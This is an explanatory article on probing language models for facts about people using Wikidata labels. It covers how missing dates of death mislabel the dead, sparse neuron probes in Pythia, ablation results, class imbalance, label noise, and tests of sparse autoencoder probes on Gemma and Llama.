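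Dates of birth don't change, but their precision varies. Wikidata records whether a date is exact to the day, the year or only the century. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* uses the recorded precision as the upper limit on how exact an answer must be, and excludes dates less precise than a century. Čuljak and colleagues found more than one date of birth for only 0.1% of people, and used the first one listed.

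### Why a missing date of death doesn't mean someone is alive

Wikidata has no property for being alive, so researchers have to derive the label from other properties. Gurnee and colleagues don't explain how they did this for their "is alive" collection. They most likely labelled people with a date of death as dead and everyone else as alive, perhaps after excluding people born too long ago to still be alive.

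*Early Detection of Social Media Hoaxes at Scale* (2018) describes a rule of this kind. The researchers searched Twitter posts containing "RIP" for the names of people in Wikidata and used the date of death to determine whether each person had died. The rule is fairly safe here because these are contemporary people whose deaths would attract attention.

In a broader sample, a missing date of death has several possible explanations:

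- The person is alive.
- The person has died, but no editor has added the date.
- The person has died, and editors have entered "unknown value", which a program that looks only for dates could miss.

A date of death is strong evidence that someone is dead, but a missing date is much weaker evidence that someone is alive. The 51% with a date of death in *Linking Speakers of the German Parliament to Wikidata* is therefore a minimum, and the paper gives it as "at least 51%".

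The resulting errors are all dead people labelled as alive. Suppose half the people in a sample of 1,000 are dead, and Wikidata has a date of death for 80% of those. The simple rule labels 600 people as alive, but 100 of them, or 17%, are dead people without a recorded date. If researchers then draw 3,000 passages from each group, as the 2023 collection's even split of 6,000 passages implies, about 500 of the "alive" labels are wrong.

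The true error rate is probably lower for well-known people, whose deaths editors are more likely to record. Excluding anyone born before 1900 would remove the most obvious mistakes, but researchers can do this only for people with a recorded date of birth.

Errors also arise when the Wikidata dump is newer than the text. The Pile dates from 2020, so every passage in it about a person who died in 2022 comes from their lifetime, but a later dump labels that person "dead". Comparing the date of death with the date of the text would avoid this.

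*The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) makes the date explicit. The researchers wanted a language model to name the place where each person died, but about 40% of the people were still alive, so the correct answer for them was a blank. They therefore first had the model complete a sentence about whether the person was alive or dead "as of 1 July 2026". Despite its flaws, the alive-or-dead label has an advantage, because, as they point out, many more texts reveal whether someone is alive than where someone died.

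Missing values can mislead even more when editors tend to record a property only if it is unusual. In Kronk's sample, 0.23% of people had a stated sexual orientation, and about three quarters of those were not heterosexual. If everyone without a statement were counted as heterosexual, only about 0.15% of people would be labelled as not heterosexual. The comparable figure from surveys by the polling company Ipsos is 12%, so the labels aren't believable whether people without a statement are left out or counted as heterosexual.

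### Which relations a linear probe can recover

A property can pass all these tests and still be hard to detect in a model's activations. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, examined why some properties are easier to detect than others. Their probes predict which property connects two entities in a sentence, not the property's value. For a sentence about a woman and her husband, for example, the correct prediction is "spouse".

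The sentences came from FewRel, a dataset that labels each sentence with a Wikidata property. The part they used has 16 properties with 700 sentences each. They removed the two names from a sentence and asked a model to restore them, then recorded its activations just before it would write the second name, when it had processed everything in the sentence except that name.

The researchers tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion. An attention layer consists of several *heads*, which separately move information between tokens. They measured what each head added to the residual stream and trained linear probes on the most predictive of these numbers, with only five example sentences per property.

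When the probe chose among five properties, its accuracy was 89.7% to 91.1%, compared with 20% for guessing. Probes that used the whole attention output without separating the heads reached 75.1% to 86.8%. A harder test used all 16 properties and added sentences that mention the two entities in reverse order. Average F1 on this test was 66.8% to 72.1%, with the best result from the largest Llama model.

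The averages hide very large differences between properties. The table gives results for ten of the 16 properties on the largest Llama model. The third column shows how many properties directly connect a typical pair of entities linked by the listed property.

| Property | Distinct values in Wikidata | Properties connecting the pair | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation | 88 | 1.00 | 99.2% |
| Voice type | 96 | 1.01 | 90.7% |
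| Crosses (as a bridge crosses a river) | 15,572 | 1.09 | 89.6% |
| Position played on team | 408 | 1.01 | 84.6% |
| Sport | 2,170 | 1.00 | 76.1% |
| Follows (in a series) | 1,706,612 | 1.94 | 69.8% |
| Child | 1,216,423 | 2.00 | 47.6% |
| Mother | 371,609 | 2.00 | 46.5% |
| Spouse | 826,642 | 2.03 | 40.7% |
| Part of | 576,931 | 1.66 | 39.8% |

Precision tended to be lower for properties with many values and for those whose pairs are also linked by other properties. Family properties show the second pattern: if Wikidata lists a woman as someone's mother, it usually also lists that person as her child. A probe that recognised a family relationship but guessed which of the three it was would be right about a third of the time. The actual scores aren't far above that, so the probes may be much better at detecting a family relationship than at distinguishing mothers from spouses.

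The number of values a property has is a less reliable guide to its F1 score. "Follows" has the most values but scores far above "spouse", and "crosses" has seven times as many values as "sport" but a higher F1. The possible causes are also hard to separate with only 16 properties. The properties with the most values tend to have the most connections too, and their example sentences share the least vocabulary. Popovič and Färber describe the evidence as correlational.

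Shared vocabulary suggests a simpler explanation, that the probes respond to words such as "bridge" instead of to the relation. To check this, the researchers calculated how much each word in a sentence contributed to the probe's answer, then compared the result with the words most typical of the predicted property. The two matched strongly in only 5.3% to 7.7% of the wrong answers. This suggests that typical words explain few of the errors, but the figure leaves out cases where a typical word led the probe to the right answer. Across all answers, the correlation was weak, at about 0.1, although nearly half of the evidence for the chosen property came from words typical of it.

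Occupation, gender and party weren't among the 16 properties, and separating politicians from singers is a different task from separating "sport" from "spouse". The study therefore only indirectly supports choosing properties with few values. Its clearest lesson for a labelled dataset is that labels can overlap. One sentence about the ice hockey player Bob Bourne says that he won the Stanley Cup "four times as a centre". The dataset's label was "position played on team", but the probe predicted "sport". The sentence supports both labels, though only the first counted as correct.

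## What the probes found in Pythia models

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues used the five Wikidata collections to train probes on seven Pythia models and find how few neurons can predict a fact about a person. They started with up to 256 neurons from a single layer and reduced the number step by step to one. If one neuron predicts the label almost as well as 256, that neuron carries most of the information, at least for the people in the dataset.

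| Model | Layers | Neurons per layer | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 2,048 | 12,288 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 8,192 | 131,072 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 8,192 | 196,608 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 10,240 | 327,680 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 16,384 | 524,288 |

All seven are small by today's standards, and the researchers used the first release of Pythia, which EleutherAI has since updated.

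### How the probes choose neurons

One layer of the largest model contains about 134 million different pairs of neurons and more than 700 billion sets of three. Nobody can train a probe on every set, so researchers usually score the neurons one at a time and keep the best. The simplest score is the *mean difference*:

s_j = | (1/|P|) Σ_{i∈P} x_ij − (1/|N|) Σ_{i∈N} x_ij |

Here x_ij is the activation of neuron j on example i, P is the set of positive examples and N is the set of negative ones. A neuron that averages 1.9 at the surnames of politicians and 0.3 at other surnames scores 1.6. One that averages 0.2 at the surnames of politicians and 0.9 at other surnames scores 0.7, and it is also useful because the probe can give it a negative weight. The researchers keep the k highest-scoring neurons and train a new probe on those alone. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* applies the same rule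 to the latents of sparse autoencoders.

Mean difference ignores overlap between neurons, so the top eight might all carry the same signal. For the long sweep from 256 neurons down to one, Gurnee and colleagues therefore used *adaptive thresholding*:

1. Rank the neurons in a layer by mean difference and keep the top 1,024.
2. Train a probe on them, with a penalty that discourages large weights.
3. Keep only the neurons with the largest weights, whether positive or negative.
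4. Train a new probe on the remaining neurons, and repeat with a smaller number each time until one is left.

The weights come from a probe that uses all the remaining neurons together, so a neuron that adds little information beyond the others can drop out even if its own mean difference is large.

The researchers separately compared six selection methods, averaging F1 over all seven models and more than 100 features, most of them unrelated to Wikidata. The table gives four of the methods. Optimal sparse probing searches for the provably best set of neurons, but it often hit its one-minute time limit.

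| Method | F1 with 1 neuron | F1 with 8 neurons | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 s |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 s |
| Largest weights in a probe on many neurons | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 s |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 s |

Mean difference is almost as good as methods that take 25 to 180 times as long. The row for random neurons is perhaps more important. Eight neurons chosen at random reach an F1 of 0.755, so a probe has to score clearly better than a random choice to show that it has found the neurons where a model stores a fact.

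### Results by model size

For each collection and model, Gurnee and colleagues took the F1 of the best layer and averaged it over the values in the collection. They published these results as graphs, without a table of figures. Their main finding about Wikidata is that larger models appeared to represent factual features more sparsely, meaning that fewer neurons were enough for a good score. The same was true of programming languages. Representations of parts of speech and compound words hardly changed in sparsity with model size, and for some of the simplest features of the text, the smallest models had the sparsest representations.

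The researchers propose two processes that have opposite effects on the one-neuron score as models grow. Under the *quantization hypothesis*, models learn features roughly in order of how much each one helps to predict text. Even the smallest model learns parts of speech, which help everywhere, but only a larger model has room for facts about particular people, which rarely help. With *neuron splitting*, a small model may have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large model may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting on the internet. No single neuron then covers all the capitals, so the score falls even though the larger model draws finer distinctions.

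A rise in the one-neuron score for occupation could also mean that the larger model has information about more of the people. Comparing the scores for one neuron and for 256 neurons in the same model would separate the two explanations. If both scores rise by the same amount from one model to the next, the larger model probably just has information about more people, but if the gap between them closes, the information has become more concentrated. Choosing the best layer also slightly favours the larger models, since the best of 32 noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of six. But the researchers also chose the best layer for parts of speech and saw no such rise, so this can't be the whole explanation.

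F1 scores are not comparable across collections. A probe that always answered yes would get 0.67 for gender, party or being alive, where half the examples are positive, but only 0.33 for a sport and 0.29 for an occupation. An F1 of 0.70 would therefore be close to worthless for "female" but quite good for "politician", so the researchers also plotted how far each probe beat a baseline that used k random mixtures of all the neurons in the layer.

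### The sport neurons and the Canada neuron

In the athlete collection, the probes found single neurons that separated players of one sport from players of the other four. For example, one neuron activated strongly on the surnames of baseball players and weakly on those of basketball players. A natural interpretation is that this neuron represents "is a baseball player".

Researchers often check what a neuron responds to by listing the passages on which it is most active, but such a list can mislead. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in the 70-million-parameter model that shows this. Across 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were the letters "he" in German words beginning "Schönhe". The neuron also responded to many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors", which a reader could not have guessed from the top examples.

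Averaging each athlete neuron's activation on every token in the model's vocabulary showed that the neurons responded to words about a sport in general, including athletes' names. The exception was the hockey neuron, which appeared to respond to Canada.

A neuron that responds only to Canadians could pass a test for hockey players. Suppose the 5,000 passages contain 1,000 for each sport, and that half of the hockey players but only 3% of the other athletes are Canadian (both percentages are invented). The neuron would then pick out 500 hockey players and 120 other athletes. Its precision would be 0.81 and its recall 0.50, giving an F1 of 0.62, nearly twice the score for always answering yes. The test can't reveal that the neuron has no information about hockey, because nothing in the dataset separates nationality from sport.

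A dataset with enough Canadian baseball players and Finnish hockey players would have exposed the problem. Wikidata records citizenship for many athletes, so researchers could balance the two groups on it, but only if they already suspected that nationality mattered. Taking the average over the vocabulary doesn't require that suspicion, so it is a good habit for any neuron that a probe selects.

### How negative examples define the concept

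The sport neurons passed the test because every example in the dataset was an athlete's name. The negatives included no passages ending in "home run" or "pitcher", so a neuron that responds to baseball as a topic scored as well as one that responds to baseball players would have.

The politician example from Gurnee and colleagues involves the same problem. Suppose one neuron in a layer responds to any person's name, another to anything political, and a third only to politicians' names. The columns of the table have the same positive examples and differ only in their negatives.

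| Neuron responds to | Random tokens as negatives | Other people as negatives | Other people and phrases such as "the Democratic Party" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any person's name | High score | Low score | Low score |
| Anything political | High score | High score | Low score |
| Politicians' names | High score | High score | High score |

Only the negatives in the last column isolate the politician neuron. The occupation collection has negatives like those in the middle column. Its journalists help a little, because some presumably appear in political news, but a neuron for political topics could still do well on "politician".

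Adding random tokens to the negatives doesn't solve this, because a neuron that also responds to something rare can still score well. In a probe for the titles of scientific papers, one neuron had an F1 above 0.95 against tokens that weren't titles, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations in the raw text. The rest came from section headings, which are so rare among ordinary tokens that they barely affected the score.

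For features of mathematical typesetting with a natural opposite, the researchers mixed two kinds of negative example. The negatives for "numerator" were half denominators and half random tokens. A similar set for politicians might be one third other people, one third political phrases that don't include a person's name, and one third random tokens. Wikidata can supply the first two groups, since it has named items for parties, elections and parliaments as well as people. But each group can rule out only an interpretation that someone thought of, so a score on any finite set of negatives leaves others open.

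### When one neuron isn't enough

Sometimes a probe using a handful of neurons performs well even though a probe using the best single neuron performs badly. Three different arrangements can produce this result, so Gurnee and colleagues warn against concluding from it that one concept is spread over several neurons.

The label may be a union of narrower features. A layer could have no neuron for athletes but one for each of five sports. If the dataset had equal numbers of athletes from each sport, the baseball neuron alone would find a fifth of them with perfect precision, for an F1 of 0.33. All five neurons together would find all the athletes.

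The label may also be a combination of broader features. The researchers found single neurons that tracked gender and others that tracked whether a person was alive. A model with those and a football neuron hardly needs a separate neuron for living female footballers. Suppose each of the three neurons has an activation of 1 when its feature is present and 0 otherwise, and a probe gives each a weight of 1, with b = −2.5. A living female footballer gets a sum of 0.5, so p is 0.62 and the probe predicts yes. A living male footballer gets −0.5, so p is 0.38 and it predicts no. Any one of the neurons would predict the label badly alone, since most women in the data aren't footballers.

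The third arrangement is *superposition*, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons, so each neuron responds to several unrelated features. In the study's clearest example, three neurons in one layer of Pythia 1B respond to the phrase "social security", but each also responds to many other phrases, sometimes more strongly. Because those other phrases differ from neuron to neuron, the sum of the three activations is high for "social security" and lower for almost everything else. Facts about people are also likely candidates for superposition, since GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons and the researchers think it probably has information about more people than that.

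Unions are the easiest to recognise, because only one of the neurons is active for each athlete. In the other two arrangements, the neurons are active together on positive examples, so researchers have to examine what else activates each neuron to tell these arrangements apart. A neuron that responds to women in every context suggests a combination, while one that responds to women, chemical formulas and the word "External" suggests superposition. These distinctions assume that the neurons are in the same layer, as they were for each of the study's probes. A model could also spread a feature over several layers, and these probes would miss it.

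### Removing the neurons

A successful probe shows only that information is present in the activations. To test whether the model also uses it, researchers usually ablate a neuron by fixing its activation at zero or at its average, then check whether the model's output changes.

Ablation worked for other neurons in the study. Ablating a neuron that responds to French raised the prediction error on French text by 8% in the smallest model and barely affected other languages. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has more than 40 times as many neurons, the increase was only 0.2%.

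For the Wikidata facts, the researchers gave the models few-shot prompts, which contain a few solved examples before the real question, and asked for people's gender, their occupation and whether they were alive. They then ablated individual neurons that the probes had picked out. The answers barely got worse. Gurnee and colleagues list this among their negative results, without figures, and offer two explanations:

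- **Earlier computation.** The model has already worked out the fact elsewhere, and the neuron merely responds to it. Removing the neuron is then like removing a warning light from a dashboard.
- **Redundancy.** Several neurons contribute the same information, so the others make up for the loss of one.

Removing the whole group of neurons that the probe selected should damage the answers if the neurons back each other up, but should do little more harm than removing one if the neuron is only a by-product. The paper reports no such group ablation for the Wikidata facts.

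### A baseball neuron with a measurable effect

In December 2023, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind published a much closer study of a single fact, which sport an athlete plays, in Pythia 2.8B. The team took athletes from Wikidata and kept 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. Each prompt contained one solved example about golf, followed by a line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

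By layer 6, a linear classifier could identify an athlete's sport from the activations at the last token of the name with about 90% accuracy. To test whether the model used this information, researchers replaced the outputs of individual components with their outputs for an athlete in another sport and measured how far the model's preference for the right answer fell. A few attention heads accounted for most of the direct effect. These heads attend from the end of the prompt to the name and pass the sport on to the output.

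One head in layer 16 was especially important. The team built a classifier from that head's weights and the model's output weights, without training it on any labels, and used it in place of all the later processing. It gave the right sport for 98% of the athletes. Because the classifier's weights come from the model, its success is much better evidence than an ordinary probe's that the model uses this information. The classifier was almost as accurate when the prompt contained only the athlete's name, which suggests that the model looks up the sport from the name and doesn't depend on hints in the surrounding text. The result applies only to athletes whose sport the model can name, because the team had excluded the others.

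The same team found a neuron in layer 5 that separates baseball players from the other athletes with an AUC of 0.893, and this time ablating it had a clear effect. Google DeepMind measured the model's *loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the right answer. The last column converts the average loss into a typical probability.

| Baseball neuron | Loss on baseball players | Typical probability of "baseball" |
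|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.167 | 85% |
| Fixed at its average | 0.284 | 75% |
| Fixed at zero | 0.559 | 57% |

Even with the neuron set to zero, "baseball" typically remains the most likely answer, so a test that only counts right answers could miss most of this effect. The team makes the same general point about ablating one of several components that contribute to an output. If Gurnee and colleagues scored their 2023 ablations by the share of right answers, their measure may have been too coarse to detect such effects.

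The neuron also gives some support to both of the team's explanations. It partly amplifies a baseball signal that earlier layers have already produced, which fits the earlier-computation explanation. When the team removed the parts of its input that overlap with the known baseball signals, its AUC fell only from 0.887 to 0.83, so it does more than amplify. The lookup also involves five MLP layers with about 10,000 neurons each, which could allow a lot of redundancy. The team couldn't trace the lookup to particular neurons and gave up on a full explanation after six or seven months of full-time work. Like the sport neurons in the earlier study, this neuron probably isn't specific to players. It also responded to baseball in news articles, to cricket, and to the "External" in "External links" on Wikipedia.

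### Later work on newer models

More recent studies start from the model's output instead of a label. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues estimated how much each MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes to an answer, then fixed all but those that contributed most at their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for verb forms that agree with a singular or plural subject. Sparse autoencoders, the usual alternative to neurons, did not give a smaller set.

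They also asked the chat version of the model 50 questions such as which city is the capital of the state that contains Dallas. One neuron in layer 23 was active when the model was about to name a state capital. Changing the strength of that neuron alone switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of the examples. A single neuron can therefore strongly affect the output of a model larger than any of the seven Pythias. But this neuron helps select the kind of answer for every state and doesn't store the fact that Dallas is in Texas, so the result doesn't directly contradict the failed ablations for occupation and gender.

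Small groups of neurons seem to be a more realistic target than single neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) starts from an earlier finding that 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B carry out addition, including sums about hours, months and weekdays. A fast method that estimates each neuron's effect on the answer recovered 17 of the 28 for plain addition and 14 of 15 for weekdays.

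Later work supports using sparse probes to find predictive neurons, but gives less support for treating those neurons as the definitive ones for a property. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) used sparse probes to predict when a model would make up an answer. Suppressing the selected neurons as a group changed the model's accuracy more than suppressing random ones, a kind of test that the 2023 work on Wikidata facts lacked. But the selected neurons came from larger clusters that carried similar information, and none was selected on all three question sets. For the same task, *NeuroActiSep* (2026) similarly found that careful selection helps when a probe can use only a few neurons, but that a few hundred random neurons recover much of the signal. If the same is true of occupation, the politician neuron that a probe selects may be one of many, and a slightly different sample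 of politicians could lead to another.

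## Class imbalance and wrong labels in tests of sparse autoencoders

In the 2023 occupation collection, about one passage in six concerns a politician, so the *positive ratio* r, the share of examples with the label, is about 0.17. A probe that always answers no is right 83% of the time, and one that always answers yes has a score of

F1 = 2r / (1 + r)

This formula gives the earlier baselines of 0.29 for an occupation and 0.67 for gender.

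The ratio also affects probes that work well. Suppose a probe detects 90% of politicians and wrongly answers yes for 5% of other people. Then

precision = 0.90r / (0.90r + 0.05(1 − r))

| Positive ratio | Accuracy of always answering no | Accuracy of the probe | Precision of the probe | F1 of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 93% | 95% | 0.92 |
| 1 in 6 | 83% | 94% | 78% | 0.84 |
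| 1 in 100 | 99% | 95% | 15% | 0.26 |

The probe's error rates are the same in every row. At a ratio of 1 in 100, 10,000 names include only 100 politicians. The probe finds 90 of them but also labels 495 other people as politicians. Getting precision back to 78% would require cutting the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.25%. This matters to anyone who trains a probe on a tidy dataset and then runs it over ordinary text, where politicians are probably much rarer than one name in six.

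### Remedies for imbalance

*Class weights* make mistakes on the rarer group count for more during training. If the data has five other people for every politician, researchers might give each politician a weight of 5. This multiplies the probe's odds for "politician" by about five, so a name that would have had a p of 0.30 gets about 0.68. The probe now finds more politicians at the usual cut-off of 0.5, but p no longer estimates the probability that someone is a politician. With plenty of data, the probe still ranks people in almost the same order.

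*Resampling* has a similar effect. Researchers can discard 4,000 of the 5,000 passages about other people, which wastes data, or use each politician passage five times, which adds no new politicians. All copies of a passage have to stay on the same side of the train-test split. Balancing the test set as well would raise the precision of the probe in the table from 78% to 95% without improving the probe.

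Researchers can instead move the cut-off, which requires no retraining. A higher cut-off produces fewer false positives but misses more politicians. Researchers should choose the cut-off on *validation data*, examples kept out of both the training and the test data. A cut-off that works when one person in six is a politician may be far too low when only one in a hundred is. No cut-off can separate politicians from other people with the same scores.

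AUC doesn't require a cut-off, and it doesn't depend on the positive ratio because it compares one positive example with one negative example at a time. In all three rows of the table, the error rates are compatible with an AUC anywhere from 0.855 to 0.995. AUC is therefore better than F1 for comparing gender with occupation, but it doesn't show the difference between a precision of 78% and one of 15%.

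None of these methods makes up for having too few people in a class. If only 1% of 6,000 passages were about politicians, those 60 passages might cover only about 20 people. A probe could learn what those 20 share, such as their country, instead of what politicians have in common.

### What wrong labels do to a probe

Wikidata labels can be wrong for reasons such as shared names and missing dates of death. The effect of these errors depends on whether they are random and whether they are in the training or test data.

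Suppose researchers flip a random share η of the labels in a balanced training set. Each group then contains some members of the other, and the difference between the groups' average activations shrinks to 1 − 2η of its original size. If η is 0.3, 40% of the difference remains, and measuring it with the same relative precision takes about six times as many examples (1 / 0.4²). With enough examples, the probe can still learn to rank people correctly. If η is 0.5, more examples don't help because the labels contain no information.

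Errors in the test data lower the score even if the probe is perfect. Let α be the share of recorded positives that are really negative, and β the share of recorded negatives that are really positive. If the errors are unrelated to the probe's scores within each true group, then

measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − α − β) × (true AUC − 0.5)

In the earlier alive-or-dead example, 17% of the people labelled as alive were dead, and nobody labelled as dead was alive. A perfect probe would get an AUC of only 0.915 on those labels.

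Errors in Wikidata datasets are often not random. Suppose a passage about the singer Joan Hartwell is labelled "politician", and the language model also associates the name mainly with a politician who shares it. The probe may then predict the wrong label from the model's activations, and the researchers would count its answer as correct. Errors that the model shares can therefore raise a good probe's score, which random errors in the test data would lower.

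### Sparse autoencoders as an alternative to activations

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested whether a different representation of the activations helps under these difficult conditions. Of its 113 yes-or-no tasks, nine use the Wikidata labels from 2023 for gender, whether a person is alive, political party and the six occupations. Another 21 come from the same earlier work and involve phrases such as "living room".

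A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts a list of activations a into a much longer list of latents z, and then tries to reconstruct the activations from the latents:

z = f(Wa + b), â = Vz + c

Here W, V, b and c are learned in training, f sets small values to zero, and â is the reconstruction. Training favours an accurate reconstruction with few non-zero latents. Researchers hope that each latent will then stand for one recognisable concept. If one latent stands for politicians, a probe has to learn one weight instead of thousands, so it should be less able to fit wrong labels or accidental patterns. However, the reconstruction is imperfect, so the latents may lose information from the activations.

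The researchers used Google's Gemma-2-9B and SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. They took activations from layer 20, where ordinary probes did best, at the last token of each text. Their SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents whose means differed most between positive and negative examples. They compared these probes with five methods that use the model's activations directly.

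| Method | How it classifies an example |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Adds up all the activations, each multiplied by a weight |
| PCA regression | Does the same with the main directions in which the activations vary |
| k-nearest neighbours | Uses the labels of the most similar training examples |
| XGBoost | Combines many small decision trees |
| Multilayer perceptron | Runs the activations through a small neural network |

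The researchers tried ten settings for each method. For each task, they chose the method with the highest AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on the test data. They did this once with the five ordinary methods and once with the SAE probes added. The difference in test AUC estimates what a researcher would gain from having SAEs available.

This procedure, which they call the "quiver of arrows", prevents the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever does best on the test data. That would make SAEs look better through luck alone. With this procedure, extra candidates can lower the final score, because one of them may be selected after doing well on the validation data by chance.

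| Condition | What the researchers varied | Range | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Number of training examples | 20 sizes from 2 to 1,024 | Best method with and without SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | Positive ratio in training and test data | 19 ratios from 0.05 to 0.95 | Best method with and without SAE probes |
| Label noise | Share of training labels flipped at random | 11 shares from 0 to 0.5 | Logistic regression and one SAE probe |
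| Covariate shift | Kind of text or name in the test data | 8 tasks with 300 test examples each | Logistic regression and one SAE probe |

In the tests of label noise and covariate shift, the validation data doesn't resemble the test data, so it can't be used to choose the best method reliably. The researchers therefore compared two fixed probes.

### Results for imbalance and label noise

With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Under the harder conditions, SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any training size, proportion of positive examples or level of label noise. The results were similar on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

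SAE probes performed best on some individual tasks, but the number of times the procedure chose an SAE probe overstates their success, especially with very few examples. When there were so few examples, several methods had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAEs.

Based on about 60 tasks, the researchers initially reported that SAE probes had advantages when data was scarce or labels were wrong. They reversed this conclusion after expanding the study, which is a reason for caution about any claim based on a few tasks.

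The interpretability company Goodfire trained probes to find personally identifiable information, such as names and addresses, for the Japanese company Rakuten. In *Rakuten SAE probes for PII detection*, Goodfire reports that SAE probes beat other methods under label noise and in languages other than English, and that Rakuten deployed them. This is a company's account of its own product on one kind of task, but it is consistent with an average over 113 tasks that includes some wins for SAEs.

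The best evidence on the Wikidata labels is a table of scores for a random sample of the tasks, including three of the occupations. The table compares nine methods. Some combine information from the whole text instead of using only the last token, and several use SAE latents.

| Occupation | AUC of logistic regression on the last token | Best AUC among the other eight methods |
|---|---|---|
| Journalist | 0.961 | 0.939 |
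| Politician | 0.981 | 0.959 |
| Singer | 0.959 | 0.946 |

The simplest method did best on all three. If the passages still ended with the person's name, as they did in 2023, these high scores don't show whether the probe relied on the earlier text or on what the model learned about the person in training.

By the formula above, if errors in the test labels are random, even a perfect probe could reach the 0.981 score for politicians only when α and β add up to no more than 3.8%. Either the labels are that accurate or their errors aren't random, perhaps because the model makes the same mistakes about shared names, or because the probe recognises names from its training data.

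The experiments have two limitations as evidence about Wikidata. The imbalance tests use AUC, so they measure whether training on imbalanced data makes a probe rank examples less accurately. They don't measure how many of the people a probe labels as politicians would be politicians if only 5% of people were. The label-noise tests flip labels at random, whereas real errors often concentrate on particular names or go in one direction, as when dead people are labelled as alive.

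### Using a probe to find wrong labels

One of the 113 tasks, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), gives some idea of how probes behave with real label errors. It labels English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent that responded to ungrammatical text was often active on sentences labelled as grammatical. Many of these labels looked wrong, including the one for "An example of these substances be tobacco".

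Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the recorded labels. When CoLA's creators had native speakers check a sample, the speakers disagreed with 13%. The models may therefore be wrong in a substantial share of the disagreements.

The single latent, a probe on 128 latents and ordinary logistic regression all agreed with the vote about equally often. But on the sentences where the vote contradicted the recorded label, the single latent agreed with the vote most often and logistic regression least often. A probe with one weight can't easily learn the errors in its training labels. Since overall agreement was about the same, the single latent must have done worse on the sentences where the vote matched the label. It is therefore useful for finding wrong labels, but it isn't a better classifier overall.

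Logistic regression found suspicious labels too, so finding them doesn't require an SAE. The same method could help check a Wikidata dataset. Researchers could sort the passages labelled "politician" by the probe's output and read the lowest-scoring ones first. A passage about the singer Joan Hartwell's third album would probably be among the first. The method would miss errors that the model shares with the labels, so it can't replace reading a random sample.

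### Historical figures and changed names

Three of the tasks are to predict whether each person in a separate collection of historical figures is male, American or a politician. On the two politician tasks, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.981 with the Wikidata passages but only 0.750 with the historical figures.

The 2023 passages can contain clues to the person's occupation, while the historical tasks use names. This is an obvious explanation for at least part of the gap. The two collections also contain different people and negative examples, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of context alone. The model does seem to have other information about the historical figures, since the probe for whether they were American had an AUC of 0.990.

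In the covariate-shift test, the researchers trained probes on the original names, then tested them on names written differently or on cartoon characters instead of historical figures. A probe that has learned a general sign of being male should still work on a male cartoon character. Five further tests used translated phrases or unusual versions of two language tasks. Across the eight tests, SAE probes often generalised less well than logistic regression.

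To find out why, the researchers tried *pruning*, or removing latents that seem irrelevant to the task. They chose three tasks on which SAE probes had done badly after the change, including the politician task. For each task, they took the eight latents with the largest mean difference, had one language model describe what activates each latent, and had another rank the descriptions by relevance. They then trained one probe on the most relevant latent, another on the two most relevant, and so on up to all eight. If some of the latents reflected spurious correlations, a probe without them should do better on the changed data.

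| Task | Effect on AUC of keeping only the most relevant latent |
|---|---|
| Detecting the phrase "living room" | Rose by 0.024 |
| Deciding whether a sentence answers a question | Rose by 0.052 |
| Identifying politicians among historical figures | Probably fell by 0.077 |

The paper's main text says that the politician score "increases" by 0.077 after pruning. But the next sentence says that the task needs all eight latents, which makes sense only if the score fell. The caption of the figure plotting these scores also says that one of the three tasks did not improve, and the appendix identifies it as the politician task. "Increases" is therefore almost certainly a mistake, or describes the effect of adding latents rather than removing them.

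The label may need eight latents because it combines narrower features, such as presidents and members of parliament, but the pruning test doesn't show whether this is the reason.

Even where pruning helped, the gain was much smaller than the original loss, so the researchers concluded that spurious correlations weren't the main problem. The best latent for "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. It represented the English phrase rather than the idea of a living room. A latent for politicians could be similarly narrow, perhaps responding only to certain spellings of names, but the researchers didn't examine this.

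### Punctuation, length and other accidental clues

Another task shows how a probe can do well without detecting anything relevant to the label. The researchers trained probes to distinguish text written by people from text written by ChatGPT-3.5. A single latent had an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. Since the probes used only the last token, this difference alone was a strong clue.

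The researchers found this problem using the SAE, but an ordinary probe would have been enough to find it. When they ran the logistic regression over about 2.8 million tokens of the Pile, its strongest responses were also to punctuation.

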